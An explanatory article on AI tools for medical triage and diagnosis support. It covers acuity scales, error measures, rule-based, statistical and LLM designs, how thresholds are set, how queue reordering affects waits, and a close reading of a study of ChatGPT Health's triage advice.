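# AI for triage and diagnosis support: errors, accountability and human supervision

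## What is AI triage, and where is it used?

Triage means sorting cases by urgency to decide which ones staff deal with first, and where. In AI triage, software does part of that sorting. Some programs ask scripted questions from a fixed decision tree, while others estimate risk from patterns in past patient records. The newest kind uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers in prose, like the models behind chatbots. In medicine, triage software is often used alongside diagnosis support, which suggests what may be wrong with the patient.

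### One patient's path

AI tools increasingly route patients' requests before any clinician looks at them, as Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues observe in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026). For example, a woman of 58 who wakes with an ache across her chest and some nausea might describe her symptoms to a chatbot or fill in her general practice's online form. The chatbot may advise her to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or rest. The practice's software may mark her request as urgent, leave it in the ordinary list or direct her to a pharmacist.

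When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a triage nurse measures the patient's pulse and blood pressure, asks a few questions and assigns an acuity level, the urgency category that largely determines how long the patient waits. An AI model may run alongside the nurse's assessment. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that estimate a patient's risk from vital signs, earlier use of health care and the text typed at triage.

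A doctor then orders a CT scan, which joins a list of images waiting for a radiologist. A program may analyse the image first and move it up the list if it detects a possible clot. Finally, the doctor makes a provisional diagnosis, and may consult software that proposes causes for the symptoms. Until this last step, the software mostly affects who waits and for how long, rather than suggesting a diagnosis. Early errors are also harder to correct. If the practice's system books the woman a routine appointment for next week, she never meets the nurse who might have noticed that she looked unwell.

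### Acuity levels, and how triage differs from diagnosis

Emergency departments mostly sort patients on five-level scales. Over 70% of those in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*). Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving intervention at once, and level 2 is for those in a high-risk situation. For the remaining patients, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the visit will take: two or more for level 3, one for level 4, and none for level 5. Blood tests, an electrocardiogram, a CT scan and intravenous fluids each count as a resource, but tablets, crutches and simple wound care do not.

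A patient's triage level affects where they go and how long they wait. At the Brazilian hospital studied in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018), patients at levels 1 and 2 went straight to a room, those at level 3 often waited hours, and those at levels 4 and 5 went to a separate fast-track area. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, estimates that between 50% and 70% of all emergency patients are assigned to level 3. The scale offers little guidance on which of them should be seen first, and much of the interest in using AI for triage comes from this problem.

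Triage determines how soon a patient needs care and diagnosis determines what the patient has, but urgency does not always depend on the diagnosis. *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (Moon, Shim and colleagues, 2019) describes a 70-year-old man in South Korea with vague chest discomfort, sweating and nausea, who rated his pain at 1 out of 10. The nurse gave him level 3. Expert reviewers said the suspicion of a heart attack was enough to make him level 2, which requires a doctor within ten minutes and an immediate electrocardiogram. A patient with a kidney stone may also be in too much pain to wait, even if the condition is not life-threatening.

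### Three roles for the software

The question that best separates these systems is what happens if nobody intervenes.

Some systems provide decision support, meaning that a model suggests a triage level but the nurse makes the decision. If she ignores the suggestion, her own level stands. An error does harm only if she adopts it or becomes less careful because the screen shows no warning.

Some systems reorder a queue, and the new order takes effect unless someone intervenes. A person still reads every scan or request eventually, so an error causes a delay, which alone can harm a patient with a stroke or heart attack. Even a program that only moves cases up the queue delays the others.

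Other systems close or redirect cases. The software directs the patient to self-care at home or to another service, and no clinician sees the request unless someone intervenes. This is the clearest form of autonomous triage, in which a system's output takes effect without a person reviewing that case. Queue software can also be autonomous, but it determines only how long patients wait.

Consumer chatbots are hard to place in this scheme. Formally, the chatbot advises and the patient decides, but the patient usually lacks the training to check the advice. If she accepts a suggestion to stay at home, the outcome is the same as if a clinic's system had closed her case. A system's role also depends more on how it is used than on the product itself. If a clinic has staff confirm every suggestion and later drops that step, it has moved from decision support to autonomous triage without changing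 the software.

### The vocabulary of error

To determine whether a triage decision was wrong, researchers compare it with a reference standard, which is a judgement or outcome such as the view of a physician panel or later admission to intensive care. Under-triage means giving a case a lower urgency than the reference standard requires, and over-triage means giving it a higher one.

Four further measures recur in the research:

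- Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the system marks as urgent.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that the system leaves unmarked.
- Positive predictive value is the share of cases marked urgent that are truly urgent.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random urgent case above a random non-urgent one, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

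Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common urgent cases are. Sax and colleagues found that nurses using the ESI had a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4% for patients who went on to need critical treatment. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients are truly urgent. At those rates, the nurses would mark 33 of the 50 as urgent, along with 158 patients who were not, so only about one marked patient in six would be truly urgent. If 200 of the 1,000 were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would raise that figure to about one in two.

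Interpreting AUC requires similar care. A model usually produces a risk score, and someone must choose the threshold, the score above which the system marks a case as urgent. A lower threshold catches more urgent cases but raises more false alarms. AUC measures how well the model ranks cases across all thresholds and doesn't measure its performance at any particular one, so two hospitals using the same model with different thresholds could miss very different numbers of urgent patients. Ashour and colleagues caution that a high AUC does not show that a model outperforms conventional triage at the thresholds that matter in practice.

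### Scale of use

Patients in England sent general practices 2.7 million online requests in October 2023, a figure that Alamoudi and colleagues cite. In October 2025 they sent 8.3 million, of which 5.5 million were clinical, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, October 2025* (2025). The rest included administrative requests. These published monthly totals don't measure AI use, because they include everything that arrives through an online consultation system, whether software sorts it or a receptionist reads it.

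Part of the growth also comes from rules and record-keeping. From 1 October 2025 the national contract required practices to accept online requests between 8am and 6.30pm, as the doctors' magazine Pulse reported in *Streeting tells 'lagging' GP practices to 'get on board'* (2025), which put the September total at 6.5 million. The statistics also began to include two more software suppliers in October. The total reached a record 8.6 million in February 2026, which NHS England's *Record GP access figures* (2026) puts at 85% above the previous February, or 53.4% after adjusting for wider coverage. The total for May 2026 was 8.0 million, with incomplete data from five suppliers, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (2026).

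In Rwanda, a national digital health service called babyl handled almost 3.9 million consultations with AI-supported triage from 2019 to 2023, according to a figure cited by Alamoudi and colleagues.

OpenAI gives the largest and most loosely defined number of users. Shortly before launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the company said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health-related question each week, as reported in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026). That is about 200 million people. The number appears to include anyone who asks anything about health, so a question about diet would count the same as a question about whether chest pain can wait until morning. The same article says that 40 million people use ChatGPT for health purposes but doesn't state a period, and the two numbers cannot both describe the same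 week. Neither number measures how many people use the chatbot to decide whether to seek care.

Testing of AI triage has not kept pace with its use. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies published from 2015 to November 2025 that examined the safety of AI triage among real primary care patients, and found four. All four tested rule-based tools or decision trees. The three with comparable results checked triage decisions for a total of 1,303 patients.

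Security teams triage too, sorting alerts by how likely and how damaging an attack may be. IT support desks sort fault reports by how much work each fault stops. Disaster responders sort casualties when the injured outnumber the people who can treat them.

### How often people get it wrong

Any error rate for triage software needs to be compared with the rate for human staff. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 14.5% to 33% for mis-triage in emergency departments, counting under-triage and over-triage together. The three studies it cites for this range reported 14.7%, 17.1% and 32.2%. All three assessed ordinary triage by staff, each against a different reference standard.

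| Study | Setting | Visits | Reference standard | Mis-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Two departments, South Korea, 2016–2017 | 1,267 | Three expert nurses reading the initial nursing record | 14.7% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Hinson and colleagues | One hospital, Brazil, 2013–2015 | 96,071 | Treating physician's score at the end of the visit | 17.1% | about 9% | about 8% |
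| Sax and colleagues | 21 departments, California, 2016–2020 | 5,315,176 | Treatments and resources the patient went on to use | 32.2% | 3.3% | 28.9% |

(The split for Brazil is a calculation from the study's separate rates for high, moderate and low acuity.)

The Korean experts worked from the notes made at triage, so their figure mostly measures whether nurses applied the scale correctly. The most common mistake was misapplying the pain score. In Brazil the physician already knew how the visit had turned out, which is a stricter test, but the researchers merged the five levels into three, so they missed any confusion between levels 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5. The Californian study judged triage entirely in hindsight. A patient who looked seriously ill, was assigned to level 2 and then needed only one type of test counted as over-triaged, even if every nurse would have made the same choice.

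The definition of an error alone can change the mis-triage rate by a factor of four. When Sax and colleagues counted only what they called meaningful errors, such as a level 3 patient who turned out to need critical treatment or a level 2 patient who used no resources, the rate in the same records fell from 32.2% of visits to 8.1%. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a small comparison of two triage scales, judged the ESI by whether 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness entered a critical care unit, and found a much higher mis-triage rate of 66.8%, nearly all of it over-triage.

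The choice of denominator matters just as much. California's under-triage rate of 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most visitors were never in danger. Among patients who needed critical treatment, about a third had been assigned level 3, 4 or 5, which is the more relevant figure for someone in the waiting room with septic shock.

A high rate of over-triage is not necessarily a failure. The American College of Surgeons has suggested that trauma services can accept over-triage of 25% to 35% while holding under-triage to 5%, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. Staff and software designers who want to miss few emergencies must accept some false alarms. A fair comparison of staff and software must therefore use the same patients and the same reference standard, and report under-triage and over-triage separately.

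There is no agreed way yet to measure any of this. Sibilio and colleagues plan to have trained experts observe triage as it happens in seven Swiss emergency departments from October 2026 to June 2027. They plan to judge both the staff and a new AI tool against the experts' decisions, and expect final results in 2029.

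## How does a system turn a case into a priority?

Most triage software is a rule-based decision tree, a statistical model or an LLM. These designs fail in different ways, but each needs a threshold that separates urgent patients from those who can wait, and where that threshold is set can matter as much as the design.

### Rule-based decision trees

Clinicians write a decision tree from guidelines and their own experience. Each question has a fixed set of answers, and each answer leads to another question or to a final category. For the woman with an ache across her chest, the questions might be whether she is short of breath, whether the pain spreads to her arm or jaw, and whether she feels sick. Some answers, known as red flags, end the questions and put the case in an urgent category. Vital signs usually have cut-offs, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90.

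The output is a category without a probability. The same answers always lead to the same category, so if a patient comes to harm, an investigator can trace the path and find the rule responsible.

The Emergency Severity Index is also a set of rules, but it relies largely on the provider's judgement, according to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, an overview of applications in healthcare epidemiology. ACEP Now notes that vital signs are the only objective data in the scale. A program that works without a nurse has to replace the nurse's question, "is this a high-risk situation?", with questions that a patient can answer alone.

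Many errors therefore come from the answers. If the woman thinks of her symptom as an ache and answers "no" to a question about chest pain, the tree may never reach its questions about the heart, and no later step will correct the mistake. Other errors come from the rules. A blood pressure of 89 triggers the cut-off above and a pressure of 91 does not, even when the two patients are equally ill. A patient whose pulse, breathing and temperature are all slightly abnormal may pass each check, even though the combination would worry an experienced nurse.

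### Statistical models

The developers of a statistical model start with past visits whose outcomes they know. The model learns which combinations of age, vital signs and complaints tended to precede a bad outcome, then estimates the chance of that outcome for a new patient. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) developed four such models using 70% of the adult records from a national survey of US emergency visits between 2007 and 2015. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a project at the Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California with records of more than six million visits.

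Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain how one tool of this kind gets from a patient to an acuity level. It takes the patient's age and sex, how she arrived, five vital signs, her main complaint and her active medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
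- admission to hospital

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts raised or lowered the risk, and the nurse can choose another level. Beckman Coulter's product page for *TriageGO*, a commercial triage tool, lists almost the same inputs and the same three risks. The work has ties to industry. The affiliations in the paper by Levin and colleagues include the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, and according to a disclosure in ACEP Now, Levin is entitled to royalties from triage software he helped evaluate.

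The choice of outcome is one source of error, because none of these three outcomes is the same as urgency. Admission to intensive care depends partly on free beds and the doctor's decision. If staff treated a patient so quickly that she never needed intensive care, the training data record her as not critical. Pain also counts for little, so the patient with a kidney stone might score low on all three.

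The inputs also limit the model. The list above doesn't include a pain score or how ill the patient looks, so the nurse may have evidence that the model lacks. Hospitals also differ in their patients and admission habits, which is a good reason to use a separate algorithm for each site, as the tool does. Someone also has to set the thresholds between levels, and that choice can change the level assigned to many patients. After three departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%.

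Developers can avoid the problem of outcomes by training a model on clinicians' judgements instead. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026) asked three senior emergency doctors in Lille to assign an urgency level to each of 657 recorded triage interviews. The best of their three models used a language model to turn each transcript into numbers, and combined these with vital signs to predict the level the doctors had assigned. However, a model trained this way can only imitate the panel. The doctors initially disagreed on 155 of the 657 cases, so the "correct" answer was uncertain in almost a quarter of the data.

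### Large language models

An LLM has learned from general text, so a developer can use it for triage without training it on triage outcomes. The developer typically writes instructions that define the categories and adds the patient's notes or messages, and the model returns a category and an explanation. Skipping that training makes the system quick to deploy, but the model's answers in this set-up are not based on what happened to earlier patients.

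Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested the model DeepSeek-V3 on nurses' notes from 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department in 2023. When the model had only the category definitions and the notes, it matched the level chosen by senior triage nurses in 54.2% of cases. The researchers then added retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents and placing them in front of the model along with the case. Accuracy rose to 80.2%. The full system works in five steps:

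1. The LLM condenses the triage note into a short summary.
2. It selects up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong triage guidelines.
3. It predicts which specialty is likely to treat the patient.
4. A search finds similar patients of the same age group and specialty among 3,000 visits from 2024.
5. The LLM weighs the definitions, guideline sections and past cases, and returns a category, an explanation and a confidence label of high, medium or low.

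Most of the improvement came from less over-triage. With the five categories merged into three, over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7% of patients. Under-triage went from four patients to three, too small a change to show that retrieval makes the system safer. The test used old notes from a single hospital, so the system never affected anyone's care.

A mistake at any step can carry into later ones. If the summary omits a fainting episode, the search for guidelines and similar patients won't take it into account. If an older man has chest pain after a fall and the model predicts that he will go to orthopaedics, the search may return cases of bruised ribs instead of heart attacks. The past cases were categorised during ordinary triage, so the system also retrieves any errors in those categories. An LLM can also invent a plausible fact or rule, a risk that retrieval is meant to reduce but can't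 remove.

In Hong Kong a nurse had already gathered the relevant facts. An LLM that talks to the patient has to obtain them itself, so the priority it assigns depends on what it asks. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had 11 models interview simulated patients based on real emergency records. After ten questions, the models had obtained between 58.1% and 68.0% of the facts the patient could have reported. For medical history and medication, the range was 43.1% to 56.5%. The newest commercial models in the test, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, scored within these ranges, but neither had the highest score in either. Not every missing fact matters for triage. In the simulated conversations that Zhu and colleagues generated to build the test, ten rounds covered 66% of all facts but 86% of those important for triage.

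An LLM may also give an answer when it should ask another question. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in September 2026 on 135 decisions from 62 cases, some of which deliberately lacked essential information. In 37 of these, the right response was to ask for more information. The best model recognised 10 of the 37 and the worst none. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning to get fast answers, so they might do better with more time.

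The researchers then asked one of the models, Jev, a separate yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient. It correctly flagged 36 of the 37 cases that lacked enough information. But it also flagged 54 of the 98 cases that had enough, so the change mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

### Choosing the threshold

If a system produces a risk for each patient, there is a simple rule for trading misses against false alarms.

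Let p be the probability that a patient is truly urgent. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless escalation (a false positive), each measured against the right decision for that patient. If staff escalate the case, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they leave it in the queue, they are wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Escalating is the better choice when

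(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

**p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

The threshold depends only on how much worse a miss is than a needless escalation. If a miss is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times worse, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Conversely, a hospital that escalates patients only above a risk of 10% is acting as if a miss were nine times worse than a needless escalation, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio.

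People have to choose the ratio, because the formula doesn't determine how much delay for many patients is acceptable to prevent serious harm to a few. Wong and Wong made this kind of judgement when they scored errors with a harm index that penalised dangerous misses more heavily. Their system with retrieval scored 13.7 per 100 patients, compared with 19.5 for the nurses' original triage and 20.3 for the LLM alone. Different weights would change these scores and might change their order.

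The ratio also depends on how full the department is. A needless escalation in a quiet department takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, but in a full one it may take the last monitored bed from someone who needs it. A threshold that suits a quiet department may therefore be too low for a full one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an emergency department receives 10,000 visits and 2% of the patients are critically ill. Its triage system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%.

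| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as urgent | 180 | 1,470 | 1,650 |
| Left unmarked | 20 | 8,330 | 8,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system catches 180 of the 200 critically ill patients and misses 20. It also raises 1,470 false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many errors among 9,800 people. Only 180 of the 1,650 alarms, about 11%, are true.

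The threshold may still be right. If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, staff should escalate a patient whose risk is just above 2%, even though about 49 in every 50 such patients will turn out not to be critical. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, the 20 misses and 1,470 false alarms add up to 2,470 units. The total would be 10,000 if staff escalated no one and 9,800 if they escalated everyone.

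But the calculation assumes that staff respond to every alarm. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each one, the false alarms alone take more than 120 hours. Staff who find that eight or nine alarms in ten are false may begin to check them less carefully, and the system's real sensitivity would then fall below 90%.

Ashour and colleagues made a similar projection, estimating that AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits than conventional triage and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even in the least favourable combination, there would be ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided, which would be worthwhile if one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms. But these figures come from exploratory modelling with assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

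### How a miss can be worse than having no tool

When software reorders a queue, a patient whose condition it misses can wait longer than she would have without it. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) describes the usual arrangement in radiology, where doctors review the images the AI marked before the rest.

Suppose a radiologist has a queue of 20 scans that each take 10 minutes to read. One of them shows an emergency, but nobody knows which. If the radiologist reads the scans in random order, an average of 9.5 scans come before the emergency, so that patient waits an average of 95 minutes.

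Now suppose a tool flags four scans and moves them to the front. If the emergency is one of the four, it has an average of 1.5 scans ahead of it and the patient waits 15 minutes. If the tool misses the emergency and flags four other scans, the patient waits for all four and then for an average of 7.5 of the remaining scans. That wait is 115 minutes, 20 minutes longer than with no tool.

The tool still greatly shortens the average wait. With a sensitivity of 90%, the expected wait would be 25 minutes, and any sensitivity above 20% would beat random order in this example. Only the patients whom the tool misses are harmed, and their wait grows with the number of false alarms, since each extra flagged scan adds an average of five minutes.

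In a real queue, the missed scan can wait much longer, because new scans keep arriving and flagged ones keep moving ahead of it. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with arrival and reading times from a Hamburg hospital. The table gives the results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the most urgent of the eight findings the software could detect.

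| Order of reading | Share of pneumothorax cases missed by the AI | Average time to report | Longest time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | no AI | 80.1 min | 890 min |
| AI, set for few false alarms | 18% | 35.6 min | 1,178 min |
| AI, set for few misses | 5% | 36.7 min | 1,293 min |
| AI, set for few false alarms, with a maximum wait | 18% | 38.5 min | 979 min |

The AI cut the average time by more than half, but the longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. Reducing the share of misses to 5% did not solve this. The false alarm rate for pneumothorax rose from 5% to 20%, so each patient who was still missed probably had more scans ahead of them. A rule that moved any scan to the front after a maximum wait worked better and added only three minutes to the average.

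Patients with an urgent condition that the tool was not designed to find go unflagged, just like those it misses. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled this situation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has cleared more than 87 triage devices for radiology. Most look for a single condition. In one simulation, a tool flagged scans showing a blocked major artery in the brain, but no tool flagged patients in the same queue who had bleeding around the brain.

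In a moderately busy clinic, patients with a blocked artery gained most when about 20% of the scans without one were also flagged. At that setting, patients with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. More false alarms reduced the gain and lengthened the delay to about 50 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues found that the time saved per patient with a blocked artery always exceeded the time lost per patient with a bleed. But under the model's assumptions, there were about four patients with a bleed for every one with a blocked artery, so the smaller delay affected many more people.

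### Why a high AUC does not settle safety

A model's AUC is a poor guide to its performance at any one threshold. In the Hamburg simulation, a network with a single AUC for pneumothorax missed 18% of cases at one threshold and 5% at the other.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. Suppose a model ranks patients well but reports a quarter of their true risk, so that someone with an 8% chance of critical illness gets a score of 2%. The ranking is unaffected, so the AUC doesn't change. But a hospital that sets its threshold at 2% will now leave patients with a true risk of 3%, 5% or 7% in the waiting room. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, a patient with a true risk of 4% has an expected harm of 2.0 from waiting and 0.96 from escalation, so the system would choose the option that is about twice as bad.

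A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that about 10 in every 100 patients with a score of 10% have the outcome. The threshold formula works only with calibrated risks. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of critical illness or deterioration in adults and found an AUC of 0.874, but found that studies often failed to report calibration properly or test the model at other hospitals.

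A high AUC can also be based on very few of the most urgent patients. The best model in the study by Lansiaux and colleagues had an AUC of 0.879. The study used 657 interviews, less than 1% of the department's 73,236 visits, and only four involved patients at the highest level of urgency. Only one of those four was in the validation set, so the study provides almost no evidence of how often the model would miss such a patient. The model was also perfectly accurate on its training data but only about 50% accurate on validation data, a sign that it had memorised cases instead of learning patterns that apply to new patients.

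Even a carefully chosen threshold may not work as intended on new cases. You et al. set thresholds on one group of cases to keep unnecessary requests for information below 10%, but found rates of 15% and 16% on another. Researchers can give a fuller picture by reporting misses and false alarms at several thresholds. Raita et al. used a related method called decision curve analysis, which weighs correct escalations against needless ones across a range of thresholds, so each hospital can find the result that matches how serious it considers each kind of error.

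### Why an LLM's confidence is not a risk

Using an LLM's stated confidence, such as 90%, in the threshold formula has two problems.

The formula needs the chance that the patient is critically ill, but the number usually describes the model's confidence in its choice of category. A model may be 90% confident that a patient belongs at level 3, and every expert may agree, but that patient's chance of being critically ill could be 1% or 5%. A label such as "high" or "medium", like the one in the Hong Kong system, can't be compared with a threshold of 2%.

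The confidence figure is also often inaccurate. An LLM generates it the same way it generates any other text, and unless someone has trained or adjusted it against real outcomes, there is no reason to expect it to match how often the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study across a range of tasks, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was wider on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones. If triage follows the same pattern, the figure would be most misleading in the ambiguous cases where a nurse would most want to rely on it.

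You et al. measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in triage. They sorted each model's answers into bands by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. The average gap ranged from 13 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash to 32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT Sol was the best of the five at choosing the right action but had the second-largest gap, at 24 points. Jev, whose maker trained it specifically to give calibrated probabilities, had a gap of 23 points.

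Good calibration is not enough either, because a useful risk score has to separate patients as well as match the overall rates. One baseline in the study ignored the patient and gave everyone the same probabilities, based on how common each answer was in another set of cases. Its calibration gap was under one percentage point, far smaller than any model's, yet it would give a patient with a heart attack the same probabilities as one with a sprained ankle.

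Jev's answers also depended on the wording of the question. Rewording the yes-or-no question about missing information changed its decision in 15 or 17 of the 135 cases, depending on the answer format. Repeating the identical question changed it in only one or two.

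## How often do tools that advise patients directly misjudge urgency?

Published under-triage rates for tools that advise patients directly range from 2% to 52%. Much of that spread comes from which cases the researchers chose, how the tool had to answer and what counted as an error, so no single figure can serve as a general error rate for these tools.

### The ChatGPT Health study

The highest figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. The team ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race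 and gender, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

Three physicians set the reference standard on a four-level scale. They chose a single correct level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The widely reported results all come from the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
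|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, rather than immediately, in about half the emergencies. It also told about two-thirds of the people who could have stayed at home to seek care.

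ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of the home-care cases when the vignette included measurements and 95% when it gave only symptoms. The second figure is closer to ordinary use, because most people at home have no blood results to type in. But it covers only four scenarios, including a sore throat and a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. Advising someone with rectal bleeding to book an appointment counts as an error here, though not an obviously harmful one.

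### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The under-triage figure is based on even less evidence. The emergency department was the single correct answer in only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). When a peer reviewer questioned the small number, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged each scenario, using the counts in the study's supplement.

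| Scenario | With measurements | Symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |
| All six scenarios | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | 33 of 192 |

Across all six scenarios the under-triage rate is 17%, a third of the headline figure. This rate also depends on which cases the researchers chose. A second case like the asthma attack would have raised it, and another stroke would have lowered it. The team ran the four textbook cases on 27 January 2026, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

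The same reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race or gender rarely changed the answer, so the 960 responses provide less evidence than 960 separate tests would. The 64 emergency responses are closer to four observations, each repeated 16 times with small changes.

The asthma case still shows a plausible way for a tool to misjudge urgency. A 36-year-old patient has wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, peak flow is 320 litres per minute against a personal best of 520, and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health noted the warning sign in some of its explanations, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

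In the ketoacidosis case, the model missed the emergency only when it had blood results. It named the condition correctly, but treated normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. Across the whole study, providing measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. For the emergencies, accuracy was lower with measurements, although the difference was far too small to rule out chance.

In twelve more scenarios, including appendicitis, a blood clot in the leg and bleeding in the gut, the acceptable answers were to go to the emergency department now or to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health gave one of these answers in 99.5% of responses. A stricter panel that required the emergency department for some of these patients might have found many additional misses, or none.

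### Relatives' remarks and crisis messages

A remark from a relative or friend who played down the symptoms had a clear effect only in vignettes where two triage levels were acceptable. In these, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. This is evidence that social context can change the model's recommendations, but not that it makes them dangerous. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. In cases with one correct level that called for care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be chance.

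ChatGPT is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a suicide crisis line when a user may be at risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when normal laboratory results were added.

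The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, and in 23 of 96 where the patient had active thoughts but no method in mind. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another. These counts support a weaker claim than the one senior author Girish Nadkarni made in Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), where he described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves told the reviewers that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. A banner this erratic is a serious fault even if it isn't inverted, since neither patients nor OpenAI could count on it.

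### The same cases in a different format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the way the study asked its questions did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically go. The company made a similar point to Medical Economics, adding that the tool is built for conversations with follow-up questions and that the company was still improving it before a wider release.

The prompt was unlike an ordinary message. It required the model to use only the information given, explain itself in at most 150 words, and choose one letter from A to D, even if the model would normally ask a question.

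A reviewer had raised the same problem before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes the results reproducible and leaves less room for interpretation afterwards. They didn't test any other wording, but they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete information than a clinician's vignette does.

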